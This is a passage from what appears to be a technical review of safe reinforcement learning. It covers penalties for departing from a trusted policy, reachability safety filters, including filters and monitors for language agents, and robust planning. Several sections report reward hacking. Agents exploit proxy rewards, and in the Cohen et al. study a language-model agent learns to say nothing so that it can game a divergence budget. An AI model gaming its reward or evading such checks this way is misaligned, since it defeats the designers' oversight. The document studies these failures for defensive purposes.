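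*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found the same problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The agent decides how much insulin to give, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one stayed close to it in action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

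They also proved that many penalty formulas have this problem. For a very broad class of penalties on the average difference in action probabilities, there is an environment in which some policy gets a higher penalized reward than the trusted one but a lower true reward. In their example, this policy doubles a small chance of entering a bad state that the agent can never leave.

On the ledge, the expected divergence added up over the whole task is 0.89 nats, a much clearer warning than 0.014. In general, this total limits how far the probability of any outcome can change. In a long task, though, it can become very large even when the differences are harmless.

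Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy measures*, the share of time that each policy spends in each state and action, with later steps discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\Big(p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\Big)$$

Here $p_k(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following π is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *k*, counting from 0. If γ is 0.9 and a robot spends its first step at the door and all later steps at the wall, the shares are 0.1 for the door and 0.9 for the wall. A policy that lets glucose drift spends its time in different states from the trusted policy, so its occupancy measure is very different even though its actions are similar.

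### A guarantee about the true reward

The occupancy measure also lets us say when a gain in the written reward implies a gain in the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues call the written reward a *proxy* and assume it has a correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. In their traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a proxy for short journeys. The two are correlated when cars drive normally, but an agent that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move freely while those on the ramps wait forever.

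The proof starts by standardizing both rewards, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the trusted policy. The standardized proxy is $\tilde Z$ and the standardized true reward is $Z$. The difference $\tilde Z - rZ$ is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. It has mean 0 and variance $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$.

The next step is to limit how much the average of this unexplained part can grow when the agent changes its behaviour. The change in behaviour is measured by the *chi-squared divergence*

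$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average can grow by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. If the standardized proxy gain is *G*, the standardized true gain is then at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For a proxy gain of 1, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Correlation | χ² = 1 | χ² = 4 |
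|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | −3.0 |

A negative number means only that the theorem doesn't rule out a fall of that size in the true reward. The proxy gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the first column shows the best guarantee available at each divergence. At χ² = 4, the largest possible proxy gain is 2, which guarantees a true gain of at least 1 if the correlation is 0.8. Moving away from the trusted policy is therefore a problem only when the proxy gain is too small relative to the divergence.

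The result also gives a penalty weight. The agent should maximize the proxy minus λ$\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with λ equal to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation under the trusted policy. Setting λ this way is less arbitrary than trying weights until one works, but the designer has to know *r*, which requires some measurements of the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that does anything the trusted policy never does. In some environments the guaranteed gain can't exceed 0, even though a better policy exists.

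Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and used its output to estimate the divergence. They tested the method in five environments. This table shows the median true reward over five training runs for four of them. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
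|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the trusted policy in every environment. The most impressive result was in the glucose environment, where the χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement and the KL penalty achieved none. In the pandemic simulator, where the agent sets lockdown rules, both penalties left its reward far below the achievable level.

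These results are for the best of several weights, chosen using the true reward that the agent never saw, so they share a limitation with the earlier grid searches for λ. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of weights, which makes a good weight easier to find. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

The fifth environment was language-model training, with a large reward model used as the true reward. The trusted model scored 16.37, a model trained with a KL penalty scored 16.81, and one trained with a χ² penalty scored 16.94. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between runs. Comparing occupancy measures adds nothing here, because only one sequence of words leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the comparison to become useful once models use tools or hold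 long conversations, because the model's actions then no longer determine the next state.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Designers often have only a model that imitates the trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this weakens a KL penalty. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.001. The agent can then take the action with probability 0.13, as in the first table, and diverge from the imitator by only 0.51 nats, even though its divergence from the people's policy is infinite.

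Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program. One explanation is that people act normally until some event occurs, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If the event has never occurred, this explanation fits the data as well as the normal one. If its program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the normal explanation's weight. After the event, the agent can then switch to maximising its reward with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it keeps doing so.

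More data hardly helps, because it rules out events that have already happened but leaves fairly simple new ones. The theorem shows that there is a policy with nearly maximal reward and a small divergence, but not that training will find it. The result is a safety problem only if such a high reward requires dangerous behaviour and the agent is capable of that behaviour. Also, no real system is an ideal imitator.

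Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A fixed penalty weight was hard to tune because it either had no effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy or stopped the agent from learning. They therefore gave the agent a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

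With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to start saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the agent received a neutral score of 0.5 each time with almost no further departure from the original model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents.

A budget of 10 nats is enough for a model to adopt a behaviour that the original model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations keep silent even that often. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per word, but the silence was no less frequent, so the total was again a better guide than the per-word average.

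This was a small experiment with seven training runs, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into behaving in simple ways that people wouldn't. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding strategies tend to be simple.

One proposal is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it. If three explanations give 0.002, 0.001 and 0, the imitator uses 0, and the agent can't take the action. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, any limit on divergence from this imitator also limits divergence from the people it imitates. Nobody knew how to compute such an imitator for a large model, so the proposal had no experimental test.

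### When the reward can be enormously wrong

A KL penalty can also fail with a perfectly trusted policy, if the written reward is sometimes wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the written reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

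Suppose that under the trusted policy the written reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and that its extreme values come entirely from errors. An agent raises the probability of exceeding *t* to 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before.

| *t* | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average written reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | About 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
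| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | About 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The agent can exploit rarer and larger errors to keep the same gain while its KL divergence approaches 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible with any heavy-tailed reward, however large the gain and however tight the limit on divergence. The true reward may not improve. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

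The χ² divergence grows, so a χ² penalty would stop this agent. This is because the bound from the previous theorem implies that a policy close to the trusted one in χ² divergence can't gain much on the proxy, as long as the proxy has finite variance.

If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward instead grows without limit as the designer reduces the weight λ. Kwa and colleagues say that independence probably fails in practice, so this result isn't a good reason to choose a small λ.

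A second result applies to quantilizers, which pick at random from behaviour above some reward threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the trusted policy's level.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for texts that fooled the larger model, using the best of them 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward at a divergence of 13 nats. This is reassuring about those models, but not about rewards from other sources, such as a trading agent's profits. Capping the written reward removes the problem.

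### Current practice in training language models

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty. The penalty was standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learns people's preferences and the language model learns to score well on it. The trusted policy is usually a copy of the language model from before this training, called the reference model.

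Practice has since become mixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general account of the field, describes the penalty as part of the standard method and adds that developers also use it when training models to reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as standard. Many newer recipes use GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the others. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

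Several 2026 papers keep the penalty. *iGRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, applies it to every token (a word or part of a word), and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) penalizes deviation from a fixed reference model. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalytic materials, keeps the penalty because the model might otherwise lose its language ability, drift from the required format or produce outputs that exploit the reward.

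*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) instead sets the weight to 0, citing earlier work from 2025 which suggested that models can perform better without the penalty. This makes sense when a program can check each answer, as in mathematics, because the reward then contains fewer errors for the penalty to guard against, while the penalty would still hold the model near its old behaviour. Removing the penalty makes less sense for an agent that can get the right answer by harmful means. These papers are evidence about research practice, and the largest companies may train their main models differently.

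Even training methods with a penalty may apply less of it than the formula suggests. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO estimates the divergence using answers from a slightly older version of the model, without correcting for the difference. Suppose the older version chose a word with probability 0.01 and the current one chooses it with probability 0.1. The word appears in the sample a tenth as often as it should, so its contribution to the penalty is ten times too small unless it is multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 10.

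In all these recipes, the penalty protects the quality of the text and limits exploitation of the reward. That can prevent side effects, but only those that the reference model would rarely cause.

### What the trusted policy must be like

In the vase example, the straight route earns 1.25 more than the detour. Suppose the designer puts a KL penalty on the choice of route and tries three trusted controllers.

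| How often the trusted controller breaks the vase | With λ = 1 | With λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| 1% of the time | 3% | 60% |
| 50% of the time | 78% | 99% |

A larger λ brings the robot closer to the controller but never makes it more careful than the controller. An impact penalty could make it more careful, because it would penalise a broken vase whichever policy broke it. Penalising departure therefore requires a trusted policy that almost never causes the harm. If the reward strongly favours the harm, a trusted policy that causes it even 1% of the time is not safe enough.

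The trusted policy also has to take the better actions sometimes. If the old controller always takes the same detour, the robot can't switch to a shorter safe route, because the divergence would be infinite. A designer could add randomness to the controller, but a random step near the vase might break it. The designer therefore has to limit the randomness to safe actions, which again requires knowing which actions are safe.

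Finally, the controller has to be safe in the situations that the new policy will reach. A controller that has always kept to the wall may not behave sensibly in the middle of the room, and keeping the new policy similar to it there would then offer no protection. If the designer knows the controller only from recordings, they can only guess its action probabilities in places it never visited.

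## Finding the states from which harm can still be avoided

A trusted controller can protect a vase only if it takes over while the robot still has room to stop. *Reachability analysis* computes when it must take over. The designer names the forbidden states, and a program works backwards from them to find every state from which the agent can no longer avoid them. The remaining states form the *safe set*, from which some available policy can still avoid every forbidden state. The agent can do anything that keeps it inside the safe set, but it may not leave, however large the reward for leaving.

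### Working backwards from the forbidden states

The designer writes a margin function ℓ(*s*), which is negative in forbidden states and elsewhere measures how far away they are. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses this form. *V* is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay away from the forbidden states. The safe set contains the states where *V* is at least 0.

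Suppose a robot moves towards a vase along a row of squares, with a top speed of 3. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves as many squares as its new speed. The margin is the number of free squares between the robot and the vase, and it becomes negative when the robot runs into the vase. The program starts with *V* = ℓ and applies the formula until *V* stops changing.

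| State | Margin | *V* after one pass | *V* after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 2, no free squares | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Speed 3, two free squares | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Speed 3, three free squares | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the robot hasn't touched anything yet, but it will hit the vase whatever it does. With one more free square, it can slow to 2, then to 1, and stop just in time.

### Braking in the worst case

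A real robot moves continuously, and its designer doesn't know exactly how well it brakes. A robot moving at speed *v* with deceleration *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. At 2 m/s with a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 1 m. If a wet floor may reduce the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the robot may need 1.33 m.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* handles both complications. It treats everything the designer doesn't know as a disturbance *d* within stated bounds, and assumes that *d* always takes its most harmful value. If the robot is safe in that case, it is safe under any milder disturbance too. The value then satisfies

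$$\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V(x,t),\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_u\min_d \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\,f(x,u,d)\Big\}=0$$

with *V* = ℓ at the end of the period. Here *x* is the state, *u* is the control, and *f* now gives the rate at which the state changes. The formula means that *V* can never exceed the current margin, and that where it is lower, the best control against the worst disturbance just keeps it from falling. Over a long enough period, *V* stops depending on time inside the safe set. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin's 2005 algorithm solves equations of this kind on a grid of states.

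For a robot moving towards the vase, the solution is *V* = *z* − *v*²/3, where *z* is the distance to the vase, *v* is the robot's speed, and 3 is twice the weakest braking, 1.5 m/s². While the robot brakes this weakly, *z* and *v*²/3 both fall at a rate of *v*, so *V* stays constant. If the brakes are stronger, *V* rises.

### Safety filters

The learner doesn't have to know any of this. A *safety filter* runs the learner's action while *V* is positive and switches to the safe controller, which here brakes as hard as it can, when *V* reaches 0. Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry's 1999 work had the same aim of restricting the controller only as much as safety requires. At 2 m/s, the filter does the following:

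| Distance to the vase | *V* | Who controls the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.67 | The learner |
| 1.5 m | 0.17 | The learner |
| 1.33 m | 0 | The safe controller |
| 1.2 m | −0.13 | The safe controller, perhaps too late |

If the floor turns out dry, the robot stops 0.33 m short of the vase. *V* is then positive again, so the learner gets control back. A robot that checks *V* only every tenth of a second covers 0.2 m between checks, so it must brake at any check where less than 1.53 m remains, and earlier if the learner might speed up before the next check.

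The filter works with any learner, even an untrained one, because the proof doesn't depend on the learner's policy. The filter does rely on the bound on the disturbance. A bound that is too narrow can lead to a crash, and one that is too wide can make the robot useless. If the designer allowed for braking as weak as 0.5 m/s², the filter would have to allow 4 m for stopping from 2 m/s, so the robot could never drive that fast in a 3 m room.

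### Updating the bound from data

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) estimates the disturbance while the robot operates. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty for every state. The uncertainty is smaller near states where the robot has taken measurements. The new bound is the range that contains the disturbance with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

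Suppose the robot estimates from data that its braking falls short of 2 m/s² by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% range extends to a shortfall of about 0.3, so the weakest braking is 1.7 m/s². The stopping distance then drops from 1.33 m to 1.18 m, which widens the safe set. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the distance would rise to about 1.54 m and the safe set would shrink.

Recomputing the safe set takes time, and the old bound may fail in the meantime. In Fisac and colleagues' filter, the safe controller therefore also takes over when new measurements make it too unlikely that the disturbance at the current state is within the bound. This check gives only a local guarantee. They also prove that if the bound holds at every state with some particular value of *V* between 0 and the current one, the safe controller can keep the robot from crossing that level, even if the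 bound is wrong elsewhere. A global version of the check tests this condition, but it was too slow for many robots' onboard computers.

They tested the method on small quadrotor helicopters that had to follow a changing target height without hitting the floor or the 2.8 m high ceiling. The learner controlled only vertical movement.

In one flight, the learner started with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while the safe controller repeatedly had to take over, which slowed learning because the data contained little information about the learner's own policy. The quadrotor never crashed, and the learner managed to make it climb after about 40 seconds and roughly follow the target by 60 seconds.

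Another flight began with a cautious bound on disturbances. After 10 seconds of data, the program replaced it with a bound that made the safe set too large. The quadrotor then measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the second trigger kept it away from the floor until a better estimate was ready. That estimate used 20 seconds of data and gave a safe set between the other two in size.

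In the last experiment, a fan on the ground blew at the quadrotor, a disturbance that the model didn't include. The quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly without the second trigger, but with it stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

These flights show that the filter can protect a real machine from a very bad learner. But the system had only two state variables, height and vertical speed. Each new safe set took about two seconds to compute, which would be too long for a robot whose surroundings change quickly. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that uses a graphics processor to compute safe sets in real time.

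### Exploring only where return remains possible

An agent exploring unknown terrain may not know which states to avoid. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) instead require that the agent be able to return to its starting state. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time could return with probability at least δ, averaged over its beliefs about the terrain.

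They define safety for policies because a list of safe states isn't enough when risks add up. Suppose a rover has a 1% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses a patch of sand. It has about a 90% chance of still being free after ten crossings, and about a 37% chance after a hundred. Whether the sand is acceptable therefore depends on how often the policy crosses it.

Moldovan and Abbeel also require a single return policy that works across the possible maps with the stated probability, because the rover can be certain that a way back exists without knowing where it is. Suppose the only way out of a valley is to the north on one map and to the west on another, the two maps are equally likely, and the wrong choice is a trap. The rover then has only an even chance of getting home.

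Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The algorithm instead uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, which keeps the safety guarantee but rules out some safe exploration. In one grid example, it treated a 20% risk of being unable to return as if it were 40%.

In a simulation, a rover explored a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Its score was how much it reduced uncertainty about the heights on the map.

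| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than the cautious rovers. The rover with the 0.70 requirement learned the most, but few operators would accept a 30% chance of losing a real rover. A requirement of 1 was impossible to meet.

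This method protects the vase only if "home" includes an unbroken vase. A robot that only has to get back to the door can break the vase on the way. If "home" means the exact starting state, the robot again can't make an omelette.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) widens the set of permitted actions step by step, starting from a few known to be safe. In a simplified example, the rover can climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 2 degrees from one square to the next. If the rover measures 2 degrees on its own square, the next square is at most 4 degrees, so the rover can enter it. If it measures 3 degrees there, the square after that is safe too. The algorithm also preserves the ability to return and requires less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's, but it assumes that each action has a predictable result.

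### Testing a policy on many possible models

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) expand a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states. Their agent learns over repeated episodes, and each policy it tries must keep the expected total cost, a measure of harm such as collisions, below a limit.

The algorithm draws many random models of how the world might work. If each has a 1% chance of being close enough to the truth, 299 models will include at least one close model with 95% probability. Before each episode, the algorithm adjusts the models to fit the data so far. It then considers the policies that meet the cost limit with a margin in every model and that visit states about which the agent is still uncertain, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Exploration ends when no policy meets both requirements.

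The safety guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

- The designer has a rough model of the world and knows a limit on its error.
- At least one policy is safe, with some room to spare, under every model within that limit.
- Random noise in the system follows a normal distribution.

With high probability, the true expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode. Under further assumptions about how smooth the system is and how quickly data reduce uncertainty, learning ends after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. However, this policy is nearly optimal only among those the agent could reach by gradual changes without passing through an unsafe policy. If a robot starts with a route to the left of a pillar and every intermediate route hits the pillar, it may never discover a better route on the right.

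The margin in the proof grows with the square of the episode's length and is inversely proportional to the size of the noise, so keeping it small can require extremely accurate models. For example, in a system with four state variables, noise of 0.01, episodes of 100 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, the closest model would have to predict each variable to within 0.0000005 to keep the margin at 1. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the proof can also require a very large number of models, but say that far fewer were enough in practice.

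In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent met the cost limit throughout training and ended with nearly optimal rewards. An agent that applied this constraint only to its average model exceeded the limit in both tasks.

They also tested a version with neural networks on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres. Training began with a policy learned from recorded drives, then improved its reward while staying within the cost limit. This suggests the approach works beyond small simulations, but the car results come from three training runs, and the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

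The guarantee is also weaker than a guarantee of staying in a safe set. If a crash counts as 100 units of harm and the limit is an average of 1 unit per episode, a policy can crash in one episode out of a hundred and still stay within the limit.

### When the state has too many dimensions

A grid with 100 points per state variable has 10,000 points for the quadrotor's height and speed, and a trillion for a system with six variables. According to *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), grid methods become impractical beyond about five state variables.

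Sometimes a designer can split the system into parts that barely affect each other. Three pairs of variables, for example, need only 30,000 grid points in total. Otherwise, designers usually train a neural network to approximate *V*. DeepReach does this for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and other methods use reinforcement learning. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a learned *V* and acknowledges that the system therefore has no formal safety guarantee. A small error in *V* near the edge of the safe set may delay braking until it is too late.

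Reinforcement learning adds an error of its own, because its standard algorithms need a discount factor to converge reliably. A common form of the update is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash *n* steps from now, and −1 from then on. The formula gives *V* = 1 − 2γ^*n*. With γ = 0.9, a state seven steps before the crash has a positive value, so the filter treats it as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value is negative for unavoidable crashes up to 68 steps away. The designer therefore needs a γ close to 1 if harm can take many steps to occur.

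### Safe sets for language models

Many safeguards for language models check one output at a time, so they may detect harm only after it has become unavoidable (*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, 2026). Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a safety filter for agents that read and write text (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025).

One of their tests used a shopping agent that had to get a cart below $50 and could remove only a few items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains $76 of goods, the agent has two removals left, and the most expensive items cost $15 and $12. Removing those two leaves $49. If the agent first removes a $5 item, it can get down only to $56, so that removal takes it out of the safe set even though it lowers the total. The filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, but eight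 carts are too few to show much.

In the more informative driving test, a model received a written description of a car's surroundings and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate *V* from the text and to choose recovery actions. When this model steered for the whole run, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-4o and 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A controller trained on the car's exact position did so in 85%.

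They also trained a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a recovery policy to it hardly improved the success rate, because the warnings came too late for the car to recover. Their own filter warned earlier but was overconfident. It detected only 56% of the actions that led to states from which its recovery policy would fail.

A filter is also weaker if it can't operate the controls itself. In another test, it could only advise a simulated driver, who ignored all but urgent warnings. Safe arrivals rose only from 26% to 42%, even though the filter was given the correct steering action and just had to put it into words.

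Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the idea to the text itself. The state is the model's internal representation of the latest token, and the forbidden states are those where a classifier rates the text up to that point as offensive. Their monitor warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. For Llama2-7b, it caught 98% of offensive responses but also flagged 25% of harmless ones. About one in seven of this model's responses were offensive on one test set, and at that rate false alarms would outnumber correct warnings.

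Their monitor predicts what the model will write if nobody intervenes, not whether an intervention could still help, so strictly speaking it doesn't compute the safe set. When *V* is low, a separate step slightly changes the model's internal state to steer it away from offensive text. Across five models, this made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive responses acceptable, though the text usually became less coherent. The classifier that defined the forbidden states also scored the results, so the method could have succeeded partly by exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

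*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses recorded data to bound the risk of irreversible harm for any agent whose actions pass through its filter.

### Naming the failures in advance

Like the 1999 and 2005 methods, all these filters protect only against failures that someone has specified. Relative reachability would penalize breaking a vase even if nobody had specified that as a failure, but a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty. A designer could use both, with a filter for the few failures that must never happen and a penalty for everything else. The penalty weight could then be lower, since it would no longer have to deter the worst outcomes.

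Even a known failure can be hard to define. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s towards a colleague who may walk towards it at 1 m/s. With braking of 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 m and 1.33 seconds to stop, and the colleague can cover another 1.33 m in that time, so it has to start braking by the time they are 2.67 m apart. But the colleague could still walk into the robot after it stops. If the designer forbids all contact and assumes the worst case, a robot that can't outrun the colleague may have no safe set. Forbidding contact only while the robot is moving avoids this problem, but a parked robot could then block a fire exit.

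Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their filter needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, and that it works for only one fixed definition of failure. Overspending a shopping budget is easy to define as a failure, but buying something the user will regret is not. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works towards filters that take their constraints in words. A user could then add a constraint about the vase without retraining the filter, but would still have to think of it before the robot reached the vase.

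## Improving a policy when the model of the world is uncertain

A safety filter keeps an agent out of forbidden states, but it doesn't show whether a new policy will do the task as well as the old one. Suppose a warehouse robot has followed the same controller for a year, and engineers use its records to estimate how often each action succeeds. They can easily compute a policy that earns more reward in the estimated model. But some of the estimates will be too high, and the new policy is likely to favour those actions.

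Robust planning treats these errors much as the filters treat disturbances, by assuming the worst case within stated bounds, but it aims to protect the reward.

### Planning against the worst model

For each state *s* and action *a*, the designer specifies an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, which contains every plausible set of probabilities for the next state. The robust Bellman equation, which Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui both used, then gives the value of a state:

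$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

As with the safe set, the planner applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 7. An ordinary planner using the midpoint of 0.75 would expect 7.5 from the first action and choose it. A robust planner assumes the worst case, in which the first action gives only 6 on average, so it chooses the second. If the true probability is 0.9, the robust planner gets 2 less on average than it would have from the first action.

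Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which an agent decides when to stop and collect a reward. With uncertainty sets built at 95% confidence, the robust policies earned about 15% less than the ordinary ones when the estimated model was exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar suggests that the loss was small because the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states. The tests were preliminary and used at most 200 states.

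### Choosing the worst case separately

The equation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This is exact only if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that any plausible probabilities for one state and action can occur together with any plausible probabilities for another.

That is often false. Suppose a robot earns 10 for each of two corridors it finds clear. A group of visitors occupies corridor A with probability *p* and corridor B otherwise, and *p* may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The robot always finds exactly one corridor clear, so the trip is worth 10 whatever *p* is. But a planner with a rectangular set assumes that each corridor is clear only 20% of the time, as if the visitors could be in both corridors at once. So it values the trip at 2 + 2 = 4 and would choose a guaranteed 7 instead.

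Designers accept this error because rectangularity makes the problem tractable. Without it, the worst probabilities in one state depend on those in other states, so the planner can't work through the states one at a time. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) show that even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can then be NP-hard. The best policy may also have to depend on everything that has happened so far. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that links between states arise naturally when several states share a parameter, and that Bellman-type equations then typically fail.

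Caution also accumulates over a long task. Suppose a delivery takes ten steps, each with an estimated success rate of 0.95 and a plausible range of 0.9 to 1. The estimated chance of completing the delivery is 60%, but the robust planner uses 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the ten estimates come from separate data, it is very unlikely that all of them are too high by the full 0.05.

Another problem, Iyengar points out, is that a rectangular set lets the probabilities change every time the agent returns to a state, whereas in many applications they are fixed but unknown. This distinction doesn't affect the worst-case value of a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. But when the probabilities are fixed, an agent can do better by learning about them. A robot that will face the gamble a thousand times could try it a hundred times and continue only if it succeeds often enough. Under the robust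 policy, the robot takes the 7 every time, so it never learns how often the gamble succeeds.

### Keeping some of the links

A designer can reduce this caution by keeping some of the dependence between probabilities. In what Grand-Clément calls an *s-rectangular* set, the planner still chooses the worst case separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

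Suppose a parcel is in the left locker with probability *p* and otherwise in the right one, *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, and a robot can open only one locker. If the planner picks the worst *p* separately for each action, opening either locker has a success rate of 0. If it uses the same *p* for both actions, a robot that chooses between the lockers with equal probability finds the parcel half the time, whatever *p* is. Grand-Clément shows that a robust Bellman equation still works for sets of models that link actions in this way, under mild conditions. The main condition is that any mixture of two models in the set also belongs to it. The best policy may have to be random, as it is here.

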